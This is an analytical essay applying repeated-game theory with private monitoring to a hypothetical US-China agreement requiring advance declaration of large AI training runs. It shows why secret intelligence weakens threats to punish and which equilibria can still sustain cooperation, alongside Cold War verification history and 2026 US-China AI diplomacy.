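# Monitoring AI agreements with secret national intelligence

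## Shared evidence, secret evidence and AI agreements

States that sign an arms control agreement need a way to check whether the other side is complying. They can admit inspectors, exchange data or watch each other with their own intelligence services, and many agreements combine these methods. An agreement to restrain advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would probably rely heavily on intelligence. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no joint inspectorate for AI, and an inspector inside a data centre could learn a great deal unrelated to compliance. The evidence would then come from satellites, intercepted messages and human agents, and neither government could see what the other had collected.

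No court or police force enforces a deal between great powers, so each side stays honest because it expects the other to notice cheating and respond. If Washington's evidence is secret, Beijing cannot tell what Washington has noticed, and it may mistake a justified response for an unprovoked breach. Publishing the evidence would help, but it can expose sources and methods, meaning the agents, devices and techniques behind a piece of intelligence. The government then faces a disclosure dilemma, because it wants to reveal the violation but fears losing the means it used to find it. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the Cold War study *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, provides some precedent for that fear. It reports that the Soviet Union began encrypting the radio data from its missile tests in the mid-1970s, when it learned through espionage how much American satellites could pick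 up.

### The reference agreement

One example of an AI agreement comes from *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI limits. Under this deal, neither the United States nor China may carry out an AI training run above a set amount of computation on covered chips unless it declares the run in advance and accepts monitoring. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and for the largest models it occupies thousands of advanced chips. The deal gives each country warning of the other's large training runs but doesn't limit what either may build, so Daley describes it as a weaker bargain than a cap on capabilities.

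In Daley's version, national law requires laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives some of those records, compares them with chip inventories, and asks for access to a site when something looks wrong. The reference agreement used from here on has no secretariat and no shared records, but is otherwise the same. The duty to declare remains, and each side relies only on its own intelligence to learn whether the other is complying.

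This setting is harsher than Daley's, but plausible. Early in 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number (they differed on other points too), and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive checking. Daley thinks the same pressures would reinforce one another in an AI agreement. Negotiators who want an agreement but cannot settle the dispute over inspections are left with a deal without inspectors.

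Daley also attaches conditions, which also apply to the reference agreement. Both states must expect AI development to continue, neither may think that a small temporary lead will turn into a lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up must outweigh whatever a state gains by hiding its runs. If a large lead in AI gives a permanent and decisive advantage, the leading country has no reason to join. The reference agreement also leaves out third countries, although a real one would need the cooperation of states that host chips and cloud services.

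### Two states and one promise

Suppose both governments have signed. Each can now declare its large training runs or carry one out in secret. Both prefer mutual compliance to mutual cheating, yet each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Each state gets 1 if both honour the deal and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 1 + g and the other gets −g, where g is the extra gain from cheating, set throughout at 5/14, or about 0.36. Each cell below gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

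| | China honours | China cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **US honours** | 1, 1 | −0.36, 1.36 |
| **US cheats** | 1.36, −0.36 | 0, 0 |

If China honours the deal, the United States gets 1.36 by cheating and 1 by honouring it. If China cheats, the United States gets 0 by cheating and −0.36 by honouring it. Cheating is better by g in both cases, and the same holds for China. Two governments that played this game once and cared only about these payoffs would both cheat, and each would get 0.

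Governments face the same choice repeatedly, as players do in a repeated game, so their conduct today can be rewarded or punished later. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. It can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round. Throughout, δ is 0.9, which under the second reading means that an agreement lasts ten rounds on average.

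The simplest threat, called grim trigger, is to honour the deal until the first sign of cheating and then cheat for ever. Assume for the moment that each state sees exactly what the other does. If both always honour the deal, each gets 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A state that cheats in the first round gets only 1.36, because the other side then stops cooperating and it gets nothing more. In general, the threat deters cheating when 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1 + g, or equivalently when δ is at least g/(1 + g). With g = 5/14, that minimum is 5/19, or about 0.26, and the δ of 0.9 used here is well above it.

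The same formula roughly shows the purpose of Daley's conditions. With δ at 0.9, the threat holds as long as g is no larger than 9, so perfect observation deters cheating unless a successful cheat is worth more than about nine rounds of mutual restraint. A decisive lead in AI might be worth that much. It might also end the game, because a state that has lost for good cannot punish the cheater in a later round. Even where the threat works, repetition only makes cooperation possible. If both states expect cheating, both will cheat in every round, and neither can gain by being the only one to stop.

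### Who sees the evidence

The calculation above assumes that each state knows what the other has done, which game theorists call perfect monitoring. For an AI agreement, that would be a meter on every covered cluster that is never wrong and sends its readings to both governments, but nobody has such a meter.

Each state receives a signal, a noisy indication of the other side's conduct. In the game used here, a signal is either good ("it honoured the deal") or bad ("it cheated"), and it is wrong with probability ε, the error rate, set at 0.1. On average, an honest round looks like cheating one time in ten, and cheating goes unnoticed just as often. Real intelligence may not be so symmetrical. A service might miss many secret runs but seldom raise a false alarm. The values of g, δ and ε were chosen so that results from different parts of the theory can be compared on one scale, and none of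 them is an estimate for the United States or China.

Under public monitoring, all players see the same signals, even if the signals are noisy. Daley's secretariat would work this way if it sent every inspector's report to both governments. If an inspector mistook a batch of ordinary commercial jobs for one large forbidden run, Washington and Beijing would both receive the same wrong report.

Grim trigger can still sustain cooperation despite this kind of error. Suppose the inspectors issue one finding about each state in each round, and each finding has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Both states stop cooperating for good after the first finding of cheating. If both are honest, the inspectors clear both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the agreement to each state is V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.81 × V, or about 3.7. A state that cheats once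 gets 1.36 immediately, but the agreement then survives only if the inspectors miss the cheating and clear the other state, which has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The cheating state's total is therefore 1.36 + 0.9 × 0.09 × 3.7, or about 1.66, less than half of what it would get by honouring the agreement.

Noise still reduces the agreement's value, from 10 with perfect monitoring to 3.7, because a false alarm will end it after about five rounds even if nobody cheats. Milder punishments can recover some of the loss. Public signals do preserve coordination, because when a bad report arrives, both governments know that cooperation has stopped, and neither has to guess whether the other has changed course.

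Under private monitoring, each player sees only its own signal and does not know what the other saw. Suppose American analysts read an intercepted message that seems to describe an undeclared run at a Chinese laboratory. Beijing does not know that the intercept exists. It has its own reports about American laboratories, which may show no violations, and Washington cannot see those. In the numerical game, each state gets one private signal per round about the other's conduct. These signals have the same one-in-ten chance of error as the inspector's evidence, so the only change is who sees them.

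The inspector's report differs from the intercept because it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A report that both delegations read at the same table meets this test. An intercept that one side reads in secret fails it, and can still fail it after the secret leaks. Suppose a Chinese agent in Washington tells Beijing about the intercept. Both governments now know what the message contained, but Washington does not know that Beijing knows. If Washington then retaliates, it will expect Beijing to be surprised, and it may misread whatever Beijing does next. To coordinate a response, the two sides need to share the information and each be confident about what the other thinks it knows.

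### What a state's own intelligence could reach

The arms control term for self-help of this kind is national technical means (NTM), which are the satellites, sensors and signals collection a state uses to check a treaty without the other side's help. The phrase entered US-Soviet agreements in 1972, but the treaties did not define it. The standard examples in *Technology and politics* are photographic satellites and the antennas that pick up telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits during a test flight. Verification and military espionage overlap heavily in both examples. For instance, one treaty limited how much weight a missile could lift but not its accuracy, and the same telemetry helps analysts assess both. NTM in this sense excludes human agents, but a state checking the reference agreement would surely use them too.

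Such systems can observe AI infrastructure because data centres and their power supplies are large physical objects. A training cluster draws electricity, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain for its chips. Daley places it between two older cases that he takes from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the missile silo and the fermenter. A silo is big, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and nobody can tell which from outside. A cluster is as visible as a silo, but its use is hard to tell, much like a fermenter's, because the same chips can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis or a military programme.

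So a satellite could probably find the building, but it would have much more trouble showing whether a particular run crossed the reference agreement's threshold. To settle that, an analyst would want to know how many chips the site holds, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. Interception or a human source might supply some of this. A government could also split a run across several firms or countries so that no single site would look suspicious. The game assumes that a signal arrives in time for the next round, but Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the model is finished and copied provides information but no warning.

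### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than the reference agreement covers. Before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a dialogue for notifying each other of AI-related security incidents, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue during that round of trade talks.

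According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the summit produced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House announced both using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) observed at the time, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, so it is unclear whether a suspicion about an undeclared training run would qualify.

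In November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The evidence for this is mostly Bessent's word. VOA did not find the understanding in any written statement from the talks, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as summarised in Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, included keeping AI under human control but no specific limit on military systems. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint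 guardrails" on AI, but he didn't describe them or give a date, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The analysis in War on the Rocks concluded that the September measures have no verification or enforcement mechanism. It classed them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that rivals take to try to avoid accidents, such as the Moscow-Washington hotline of 1963. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding. The two countries continue to compete alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

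In early December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two militaries had held working-level talks in November on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. They were also trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress was slow, partly because officials in Washington disagreed among themselves.

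## Theory: why private signals weaken the threat to punish

The threat to punish violations of the reference agreement deters cheating only if a state that receives a report suggesting cheating is willing to act on it. That willingness depends heavily on whether the other side has seen the same report.

Game theorists test a threat by asking whether it belongs to an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. A threat fails this test if the player would rather not carry it out when the occasion arises. If signals are noisy, a state will eventually have to decide whether to punish the other, even when both are honest.

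### When both governments read the same report

Suppose the joint inspectors are back and both states use grim trigger. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, whose laboratory game has the same values of g, δ and ε as the game used here, give the condition for this to be an equilibrium:

(1 − 2ε)(1 − ε) − ε(2 − ε)g ≥ g(1 − δ)/δ

The first term, 0.72 here, is how much cheating lowers the agreement's chance of surviving the round. The second term accounts for the 0.19 chance that at least one false finding would have ended the agreement anyway. With these numbers, the left side is about 0.65 and the right side about 0.04, so the condition holds easily. Noise raises the smallest workable discount factor from 0.26 to about 0.35, which is still far below 0.9.

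Each state also has reason to carry out the threat. After a public finding of cheating, Washington expects Beijing to cheat from the next round on, and would lose 0.36 a round by continuing to honour the deal. Beijing reasons the same way. If both states are following strategies that tell them to comply, the finding must be an error. Both governments may be sure of this, but each still acts on the finding because it expects the other to. *Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Aoyagi 2005) makes the same point about a cartel that watches the public market price. A low enough price sets off the punishment whether a member cheated or demand was weak.

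Economists usually multiply a stream of payoffs by 1 − δ, which here means dividing the total by 10, so that unbroken cooperation is worth 1. On that scale, the earlier total of 3.7 for public grim trigger becomes

(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δε(2 − ε)) = 0.1/0.271 ≈ 0.37.

More lenient strategies do better. Aoyagi and colleagues mention two kinds, one that punishes only after several bad signals in a row and one that punishes each bad signal with a small probability. Suppose the two governments respond to each bad finding with a public lottery that ends the agreement one time in sixteen. With these numbers, that is still just enough to deter cheating, and the agreement is now worth about 0.90. The lottery has to be public too, or the governments could not switch together.

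### When each government reads only its own report

Without inspectors, each state has only its own secret reports, and the errors in them are independent of those in the other side's. Both governments honour the deal in the first round, as grim trigger requires. American analysts then read an intercept that seems to describe an undeclared training run.

If Washington is certain that Beijing complied, it must conclude that the intercept is a false alarm. Washington also has to guess what Beijing will do next, which depends on Beijing's report about American laboratories. The United States complied, so that report was good with probability 0.9. Most likely, therefore, Beijing has seen nothing wrong and will honour the deal in the next round.

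Washington's options are easier to compare once we know what grim trigger is worth to the United States in each situation the two states could be in. The values are totals, before dividing by 10.

| Situation at the start of a round | Value to the United States |
|---|---|
| Both still cooperate | 4.02 |
| Only the United States has switched to cheating | 1.49 |
| Only China has switched to cheating | −0.39 |
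| Both have switched | 0 |

A state that switches alone gets 1.36 in each round until the other notices, and it escapes notice with probability 0.1 each time. Its total is 1.36/(1 − 0.9 × 0.1), or 1.49. The state that is still cooperating gets −0.36 in each of those rounds, for a total of −0.39. If both cooperate, each gets 1 now. In the next round, both are still cooperating with probability 0.81, and each state has a probability of 0.09 of being the only one to have switched. The value V of mutual cooperation to each state satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.81V + 0.09 × 1.49 − 0.09 × 0.39), which gives 4.02.

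If Washington punishes from now on, it gets 1.49 if Beijing is still cooperating and nothing otherwise. The expected value is 0.9 × 1.49 = 1.34, or 0.13 on the scale where unbroken cooperation is worth 1. If Washington ignores this one report and returns to grim trigger afterwards, it gets 0.9 × 4.02 − 0.1 × 0.39 = 3.58, or 0.36. Ignoring the report is worth more than twice as much, so Washington does that and keeps cooperating.

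Beijing can predict that Washington will blame a bad first-round report on error, so it can cheat in that round without provoking a response. The punishment would be severe enough to deter Beijing if Washington were bound to retaliate, since honouring the deal would then be worth 0.40 to Beijing and cheating only 0.15. But Washington would rather not retaliate, so the plan fails in the first round.

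### Why better intelligence doesn't rescue the threat

The reason behind this calculation applies beyond these particular numbers. Because the two reports err independently, Washington expects Beijing to cooperate next with probability 0.9 whether its own report is good or bad. Under grim trigger, Washington cooperates after a good report and cheats after a bad one, even though it faces the same prospects in both cases. Unless the two actions are worth exactly the same, one of those choices is a mistake. So a plan to cooperate with certainty and to punish a single bad private signal with certainty cannot be an equilibrium. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, likewise report that grim trigger is not an equilibrium when private signals are independent and nearly perfect.

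The problem can persist after the first round, once each side has had time to become suspicious. Suppose both states have followed grim trigger for several rounds and Washington has had only good reports. Washington now puts the chance that Beijing is still cooperating at about 0.89, since Beijing may have had a false alarm of its own. A bad report is now real evidence, because it could mean that Beijing has started to retaliate. It lowers the chance that Beijing will honour the deal in the next round to about 0.42. Even so, ignoring the report is worth 0.15 and punishing only 0.06. Punishing can be the better choice only when the chance that Beijing will honour the deal falls below roughly one in seven.

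More accurate collection makes the first-round problem worse. If the error rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, ignoring the first bad report is worth about 0.85 and punishing it about 0.14. Washington is certain at either error rate that this report is a false alarm, but the lower rate makes it more confident that Beijing saw nothing wrong. With public reports, by contrast, the same improvement would raise the value of grim trigger from 0.37 to about 0.85.

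Bhaskar and van Damme (1997), in *Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring*, found the same problem in a game between a lychee trader and a mango trader. Each can send the other good fruit or cheaper bad fruit, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. If both traders could see what arrived, the loss from spoilage would shrink to nothing as spoilage became rarer. When only the recipient can see it, a trader who is certain that his partner sent good fruit blames any bad fruit on the journey, however rare spoilage is, and does not retaliate. Bad fruit never arrives looking good in this example, so the result doesn't depend on false alarms and missed violations being equally common. That matters for the reference agreement, where the two error rates would probably differ.

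### Secret price cuts and the loss of a shared history

Economists first studied this problem in cartels. Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964) considers firms that agree on a high price and are then tempted to offer secret discounts. Each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' prices, so when customers leave, it has to decide whether a rival lured them away or they left for some ordinary reason. Stigler called policing such an agreement a problem in the theory of information. Dennis Carlton and Sam Peltzman's *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the firm to a gambler who wonders whether a die is loaded. Losing 20 rounds out of 50, when he expected to lose 15, could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 is much harder to attribute to chance.

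Cheating is therefore easier to detect when there are more observations. Stigler calculated that, with two sellers whose customers return 95 per cent of the time, a secret discounter can raise its sales by 6.9 per cent before its rival becomes suspicious if the market has 20 established buyers, but by only 1.5 per cent if it has 400. Large training runs are few, so governments policing the reference agreement would be closer to the 20-buyer case. Stigler also expected collusion to work better against government purchasers that open sealed bids in public, because everyone then learns each seller's price. Other buyers have reason to invent offers. An intelligence service would have a similar problem with a source who profits from accusing a foreign laboratory.

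Stigler was mostly concerned with detection. He assumed that once rivals discover a firm's discount, they will match it and the firm will lose its advantage. Later theorists asked whether a firm with private evidence would want to respond at all. Grim trigger fails at this step in the reference agreement.

In *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2008) attributes the difficulty to the loss of a shared record. Each player has to infer the other's plans, which depend on signals it cannot see. After ten rounds of the reference agreement, Beijing could hold any of 1,024 sequences of good and bad reports about the United States. Washington would have to use its own record to estimate how likely each sequence was, knowing that Beijing was trying to do the same.

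### Matsushima's negative result

Hitoshi Matsushima proved a theorem about this difficulty in *On the theory of repeated games with private information. I* (1991). Folk theorems, the usual results for repeated games, show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes. Matsushima called his result an anti-folk theorem. In his example, the players can do no better than repeat the outcome of the one-shot game, even if each can observe the other's choices almost perfectly. In the reference agreement, that would mean both states cheating in every round.

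According to *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (Sekiguchi, 2000), the result assumes that signals are private and independent, so a player can learn nothing from its own signal about what the others saw. It also assumes that players use pure strategies, which never leave a choice to chance. Sekiguchi presents the result as general, while Matsushima's abstract limits it to "reasonable" pure-strategy equilibria. The qualification probably deals with ties. A player that is exactly indifferent between honouring and cheating would lose nothing by basing its choice on a report, even one with no useful information.

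Private evidence doesn't by itself make cooperation impossible, so the theorem is narrower than its name suggests. *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Matsushima, 2004) later proved a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals and no communication. But permanent punishment is still a poor way to support cooperation. *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private* (Compte, 2002) studied all equilibria in which a player that starts cheating never goes back to cooperating. When the players are patient enough, each gets almost nothing in those equilibria beyond what it would get if the other did its worst, which is 0 in the game used here. This counts against leaving an AI agreement permanently at the first private sign of a violation.

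### Two generals

The coordinated attack problem illustrates the role of common knowledge. Two generals camp on opposite hills and can defeat the enemy in the valley only if they attack together. They communicate by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. One general sends an order to attack at dawn but won't move until he knows it arrived. The other sends a confirmation but can't be sure it arrived.

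Sending more messengers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose there is a smallest number of delivered messages after which both generals attack. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. His colleague must then attack even without that message, or leave him to fight alone. But then one message fewer would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. If neither general will risk attacking alone, no exchange of messages that might get lost can get them to attack.

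A secret intercept is like an order that has reached only one general. A Chinese agent who leaks it to Beijing in effect delivers one message, and an American source who reports the leak delivers another, but no number of such leaks makes the intercept common knowledge. The generals' task is easier in that they want the same thing, whereas each government is also tempted to cheat. But the generals tolerate no risk, while governments routinely act on probabilities. In the numerical game, Washington doesn't have to be certain that Beijing has stopped cooperating before it punishes, but it does need good reason to think so, and a first bad report isn't good reason.

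### Which assumptions matter

The argument depends most on the two sides' signals being independent. If the intercept had also suggested that Beijing was about to stop cooperating, Washington would have had a reason to act on it, and perfectly correlated signals are as good as public. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for the reference agreement, because American analysts would be judging Chinese sites and Chinese analysts American ones, using different sources with different gaps. However, a chipmaker's faulty shipping records could still mislead both sides.

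The number of players matters less. More observers would produce more evidence, but Aoyagi argues that the same reasoning applies to each of them. A British analyst who is certain that China is complying will also treat a bad report as an error and expect other services to have seen nothing suspicious. Having several observers helps when they can compare what they saw, but the game does not allow this.

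The model also rules out a public announcement. Washington retaliates with a secret training run, which Beijing may not detect. A government could instead declare that it was leaving the agreement, and both sides would then know that cooperation had ended. Communication can restore a good deal of cooperation, but it doesn't automatically make grim trigger work, because a state that receives a report of cheating and believes it is false has little reason to share it.

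The least realistic assumption is that Washington begins with complete confidence in Beijing, which no American government would have. If Washington thought there was a one-in-ten chance that Beijing would cheat in the first round, the same intercept would raise that to one in two, and Washington would then learn something from it. Game theorists build this doubt into the strategies by having each side cheat with some probability from the start. Sekiguchi used such mixed strategies to show that nearly full cooperation is possible when the signals are accurate enough.

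## Theory: cooperation without shared evidence

In theory, two governments can cooperate even if they cannot show each other their evidence, and economists have found two main ways to do it. In a belief-based equilibrium, each side starts out unsure whether the other means to comply, so a bad report is informative, and a player's best choice depends on what it thinks the other has seen. In a belief-free equilibrium, each side responds to bad reports just often enough that its rival neither gains nor loses by cheating, so a player's best choice doesn't depend on those beliefs.

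### Starting from doubt

Grim trigger failed because Washington began with complete confidence in Beijing and so blamed the first bad report on error. *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (Sekiguchi 1997) removes that confidence by having each player choose at random, before the first round, between grim trigger and cheating in every round. The odds are set so that the other player is indifferent between the same two plans. Sekiguchi explained three years later that this makes the problem much simpler, because a player needs to know only the probability that its rival is still cooperating. The player honours the deal while that probability is above a threshold and cheats once it falls below.

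In the running game the threshold is about 0.13, the "one in seven" of the earlier calculation. It is very low because an agreement that should last ten rounds is worth too much for Washington to risk lightly. Washington would punish a bad first-round report only if it had begun with at least a 39 per cent suspicion that Beijing meant to cheat throughout. If Washington starts with a 40 per cent suspicion and the first report is good, its confidence that Beijing will honour the deal in the next round rises to 0.84. A bad report in the second round then lowers that confidence only to 0.33, still above the threshold, so Washington doesn't punish it.

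Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, use a device from Glenn Ellison to make patient players behave like impatient ones. The players divide the rounds among several separate games and never let evidence from one game affect how they play another. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form the first game, and rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form the second. The next round of the same game is then nine rounds away, so its weight is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39, and the threshold rises to 0.79.

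Each government then starts each game with grim trigger 79 per cent of the time and with constant cheating the other 21 per cent. A good first report raises Washington's confidence to 0.87, and a bad one cuts it to 0.27. Even after a long run of good reports, a bad one cuts it from 0.89 to 0.42, well below the threshold. Washington is therefore always willing to punish when the plan requires it. The agreement is worth about 0.68 to each state, on the scale where unbroken cooperation is worth 1. A public lottery that erased the record in about 60 per cent of rounds would have a similar effect and could bring the value close to 0.80.

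Better intelligence helps here, although it made the plain grim trigger strategy harder to sustain. Bhaskar and Obara show that as errors become rare, cooperation can become nearly complete in any prisoner's dilemma, and also with more than two players. Sekiguchi's original proof needed an extra condition on the payoffs.

The nine separate games are hard to imagine in practice, though. If a round lasted three months, Washington would answer a suspicious report more than two years later, and in the meantime it would treat Beijing as if the report had never arrived.

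### Keeping the rival indifferent

The second route dates from 2002, when Michele Piccione applied it to the prisoner's dilemma, as did Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki with a simpler construction. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004) defines the general idea. After any private history, each player's plan is the best available whatever the other player has seen, so neither has to guess at the other's secret information.

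In the simplest version, each government looks only at its latest report. It honours the deal with probability p after a good report and with a lower probability q after a bad one. The gap between p and q has to make the other side exactly indifferent between honouring the deal and breaking it.

Suppose Beijing is deciding whether to cheat in this round. Cheating gains it g immediately, whatever Washington does. It also raises the chance that Washington gets a bad report from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. A bad report in place of a good one makes Washington less likely to honour the deal next round, by p − q. Whenever Washington cheats next round instead of honouring the deal, Beijing loses 1 + g, whichever action Beijing itself takes. That loss comes one round later, so Beijing multiplies it by δ. The gain and the expected loss cancel when

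g = δ(1 − 2ε)(p − q)(1 + g)

which gives

p − q = g / (δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + g)).

Aoyagi and colleagues derive the same formula. In the running game it comes to 0.357/(0.9 × 0.8 × 1.357), or about 0.37. The best choice for both states is p = 1, so that neither ever punishes after a good report. Each then responds to a bad report by cheating for one round about 37 per cent of the time and otherwise ignores it. The next round depends only on the next report. (The formula also predicts how sharply people should react to bad signals, which experimenters have tested.)

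To find what the agreement is worth, suppose Beijing always honours it. It may as well, since it is indifferent. It gets 1 in the first round. In each later round, Washington has received a false alarm with probability 0.1 and acts on it with probability 0.37, so Beijing faces punishment about 3.7 per cent of the time. Each punishment costs it 1.36, which leaves an average of 0.95 a round. The first round has a weight of 0.1 and the rest a combined weight of 0.9, so the total is about 0.96. In general the value is

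1 − εg/(1 − 2ε).

We can check this by calculating what the state gets if it always cheats, which should be the same if it is indifferent. It gets 1.36 in the first round. After that, Washington receives a bad report 90 per cent of the time and punishes 37 per cent of those, so it honours the deal in 67 per cent of rounds and the state averages 0.91. The weighted total is again 0.96. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski 2007) works through a game with different payoffs, and its condition for indifference matches the formula when g is 1.

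| Arrangement | Value to each state |
|---|---|
| Perfect observation, grim trigger | 1 |
| Public reports, grim trigger | 0.37 |
| Public reports, one-in-sixteen lottery after each bad finding | 0.90 |
| Private reports, initial doubt, nine separate games | 0.68 |
| Private reports, each rival kept indifferent | 0.96 |

In theory, then, states can keep evidence private without losing much of the agreement's value. The last arrangement does better than the public lottery, because the lottery can end the agreement for both states when either fails a check, while under this arrangement one state suffers for one round. The advantage doesn't come from secrecy, since Aoyagi and colleagues note that the same strategies are also an equilibrium when the reports are public.

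The result also holds when the two error rates differ, as they probably would for an intelligence service. Suppose a service misses six secret training runs in ten but raises a false alarm in only 2 per cent of honest rounds. By the same reasoning, it should punish a bad report about 77 per cent of the time, and the agreement is worth 0.98. Missed violations make a harsher response necessary, but value is lost only when a false alarm leads to punishment. With these payoffs, the scheme works only if a bad report is at least 29 percentage points more likely when the other side has cheated than when it hasn't. Below that threshold, even certain punishment won't deter cheating.

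A larger gain from cheating, g, is a more serious problem. With one-in-ten errors, no value of p − q can deter a state once g exceeds about 2.6, whereas grim trigger with perfect observation works up to 9. Most of the difference comes from the noise, since grim trigger with public but equally noisy reports fails at about 2.4. If a secret run could bring a lead worth several rounds of mutual restraint, sharing the reports would not by itself make the threat of punishment enough to deter it.

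### How far the results extend

Ely and colleagues found that the prisoner's dilemma is apparently an exception. In that game, belief-free strategies can support a wide enough range of outcomes for a folk theorem when signals are nearly perfect and the players are patient. In most other games they cannot, even as the noise vanishes. A result for a choice between "honour" and "cheat" may therefore not apply to real governments, which could also exceed the threshold slightly or hugely, declare a run late, or split it among several sites.

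Matsushima's 2004 folk theorem allows very noisy signals but requires patient players. They keep to one action throughout a long review phase and judge each other at the end on all the evidence. Over 20 rounds, an honest state would produce about two bad reports and one that always cheated about 18, so mistaking one for the other would be extremely rare. But an agreement with a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving 20 rounds. With a review that long, Washington could also learn of a forbidden programme well after the models were finished.

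Yamamoto (2012), in *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence*, extended the method to a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players, whose signals must be independent or nearly so. Larger groups must agree on whom to punish, and since they cannot talk, they set aside some phases to communicate through their actions. In an AI agreement, the members would have to use compliance and violation as a code. Yamamoto reports that Takuo Sugaya then dropped the independence requirement for groups of at least four. Sugaya's later general folk theorem covers almost any game and almost any private signals, if each player can receive enough different signals and is sufficiently patient. It shows that cooperation is possible in principle, but the patience it requires could mean an agreement far longer than ten rounds.

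Kandori (2006), in *Chicken in Prison*, relaxed the belief-free condition. In his "weakly belief-free" equilibria, a player can ignore most of its rival's history but must estimate the rival's latest signal. In his example, players cooperate after a good signal and cheat after a bad one. They strictly prefer to follow this rule, so nobody has to randomise. Each gets about 0.64 when δ is 0.99, while belief-free strategies in the same game give the two players at most 8/7 in total, or 0.57 each on average.

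The example depends on two assumptions that fit the reference agreement poorly. The discount factor must be at least 0.98954, so the game must last at least about 96 rounds on average. The signals must also be correlated so that two cooperating players never (or hardly ever) both get bad signals in the same round. That fits two firms sharing a market, since a customer who leaves one often goes to the other. Under the agreement, though, a false alarm in Washington gives no reason to think that one in Beijing is less likely.

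### Could a government play this way?

Exact indifference is a demanding requirement. If Washington answered bad reports only 30 per cent of the time, Beijing would gain about 0.06 by cheating in each round, so it would cheat. If Washington answered 45 per cent of them, Beijing would strictly prefer to comply. But a country punishes the other in this game by cheating for a round, and Beijing would now lose by doing that. It would therefore stop punishing Washington, so Washington could cheat without consequence.

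To get the number right, Washington would have to know how much Beijing gains from a secret run and how patient it is. Beijing would also have to know how often American intelligence makes mistakes, or it could not tell that it was indifferent. The theory assumes that the reports are secret but their accuracy is common knowledge. In practice, a government that keeps its reports secret will usually work hard to hide their accuracy from rivals too.

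Randomising is also awkward, because a president is unlikely to decide at random whether to retaliate against China. Aoyagi and colleagues offer a more natural reading, in which a mixed strategy describes a population of opponents who each follow a definite plan. On this view, Beijing's leaders know whether they are conditional cooperators or signed with no intention of complying, but Washington doesn't.

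This reading suits the belief-based route because the only randomness comes at the start. It also makes the numerical conditions easier to meet, since a government that is set on cheating doesn't have to be indifferent. Washington's initial trust only has to be high enough for it to cooperate and low enough for a bad report to change its mind. The earlier figures show how narrow that range can be, and how quickly good reports raise Washington's trust above it.

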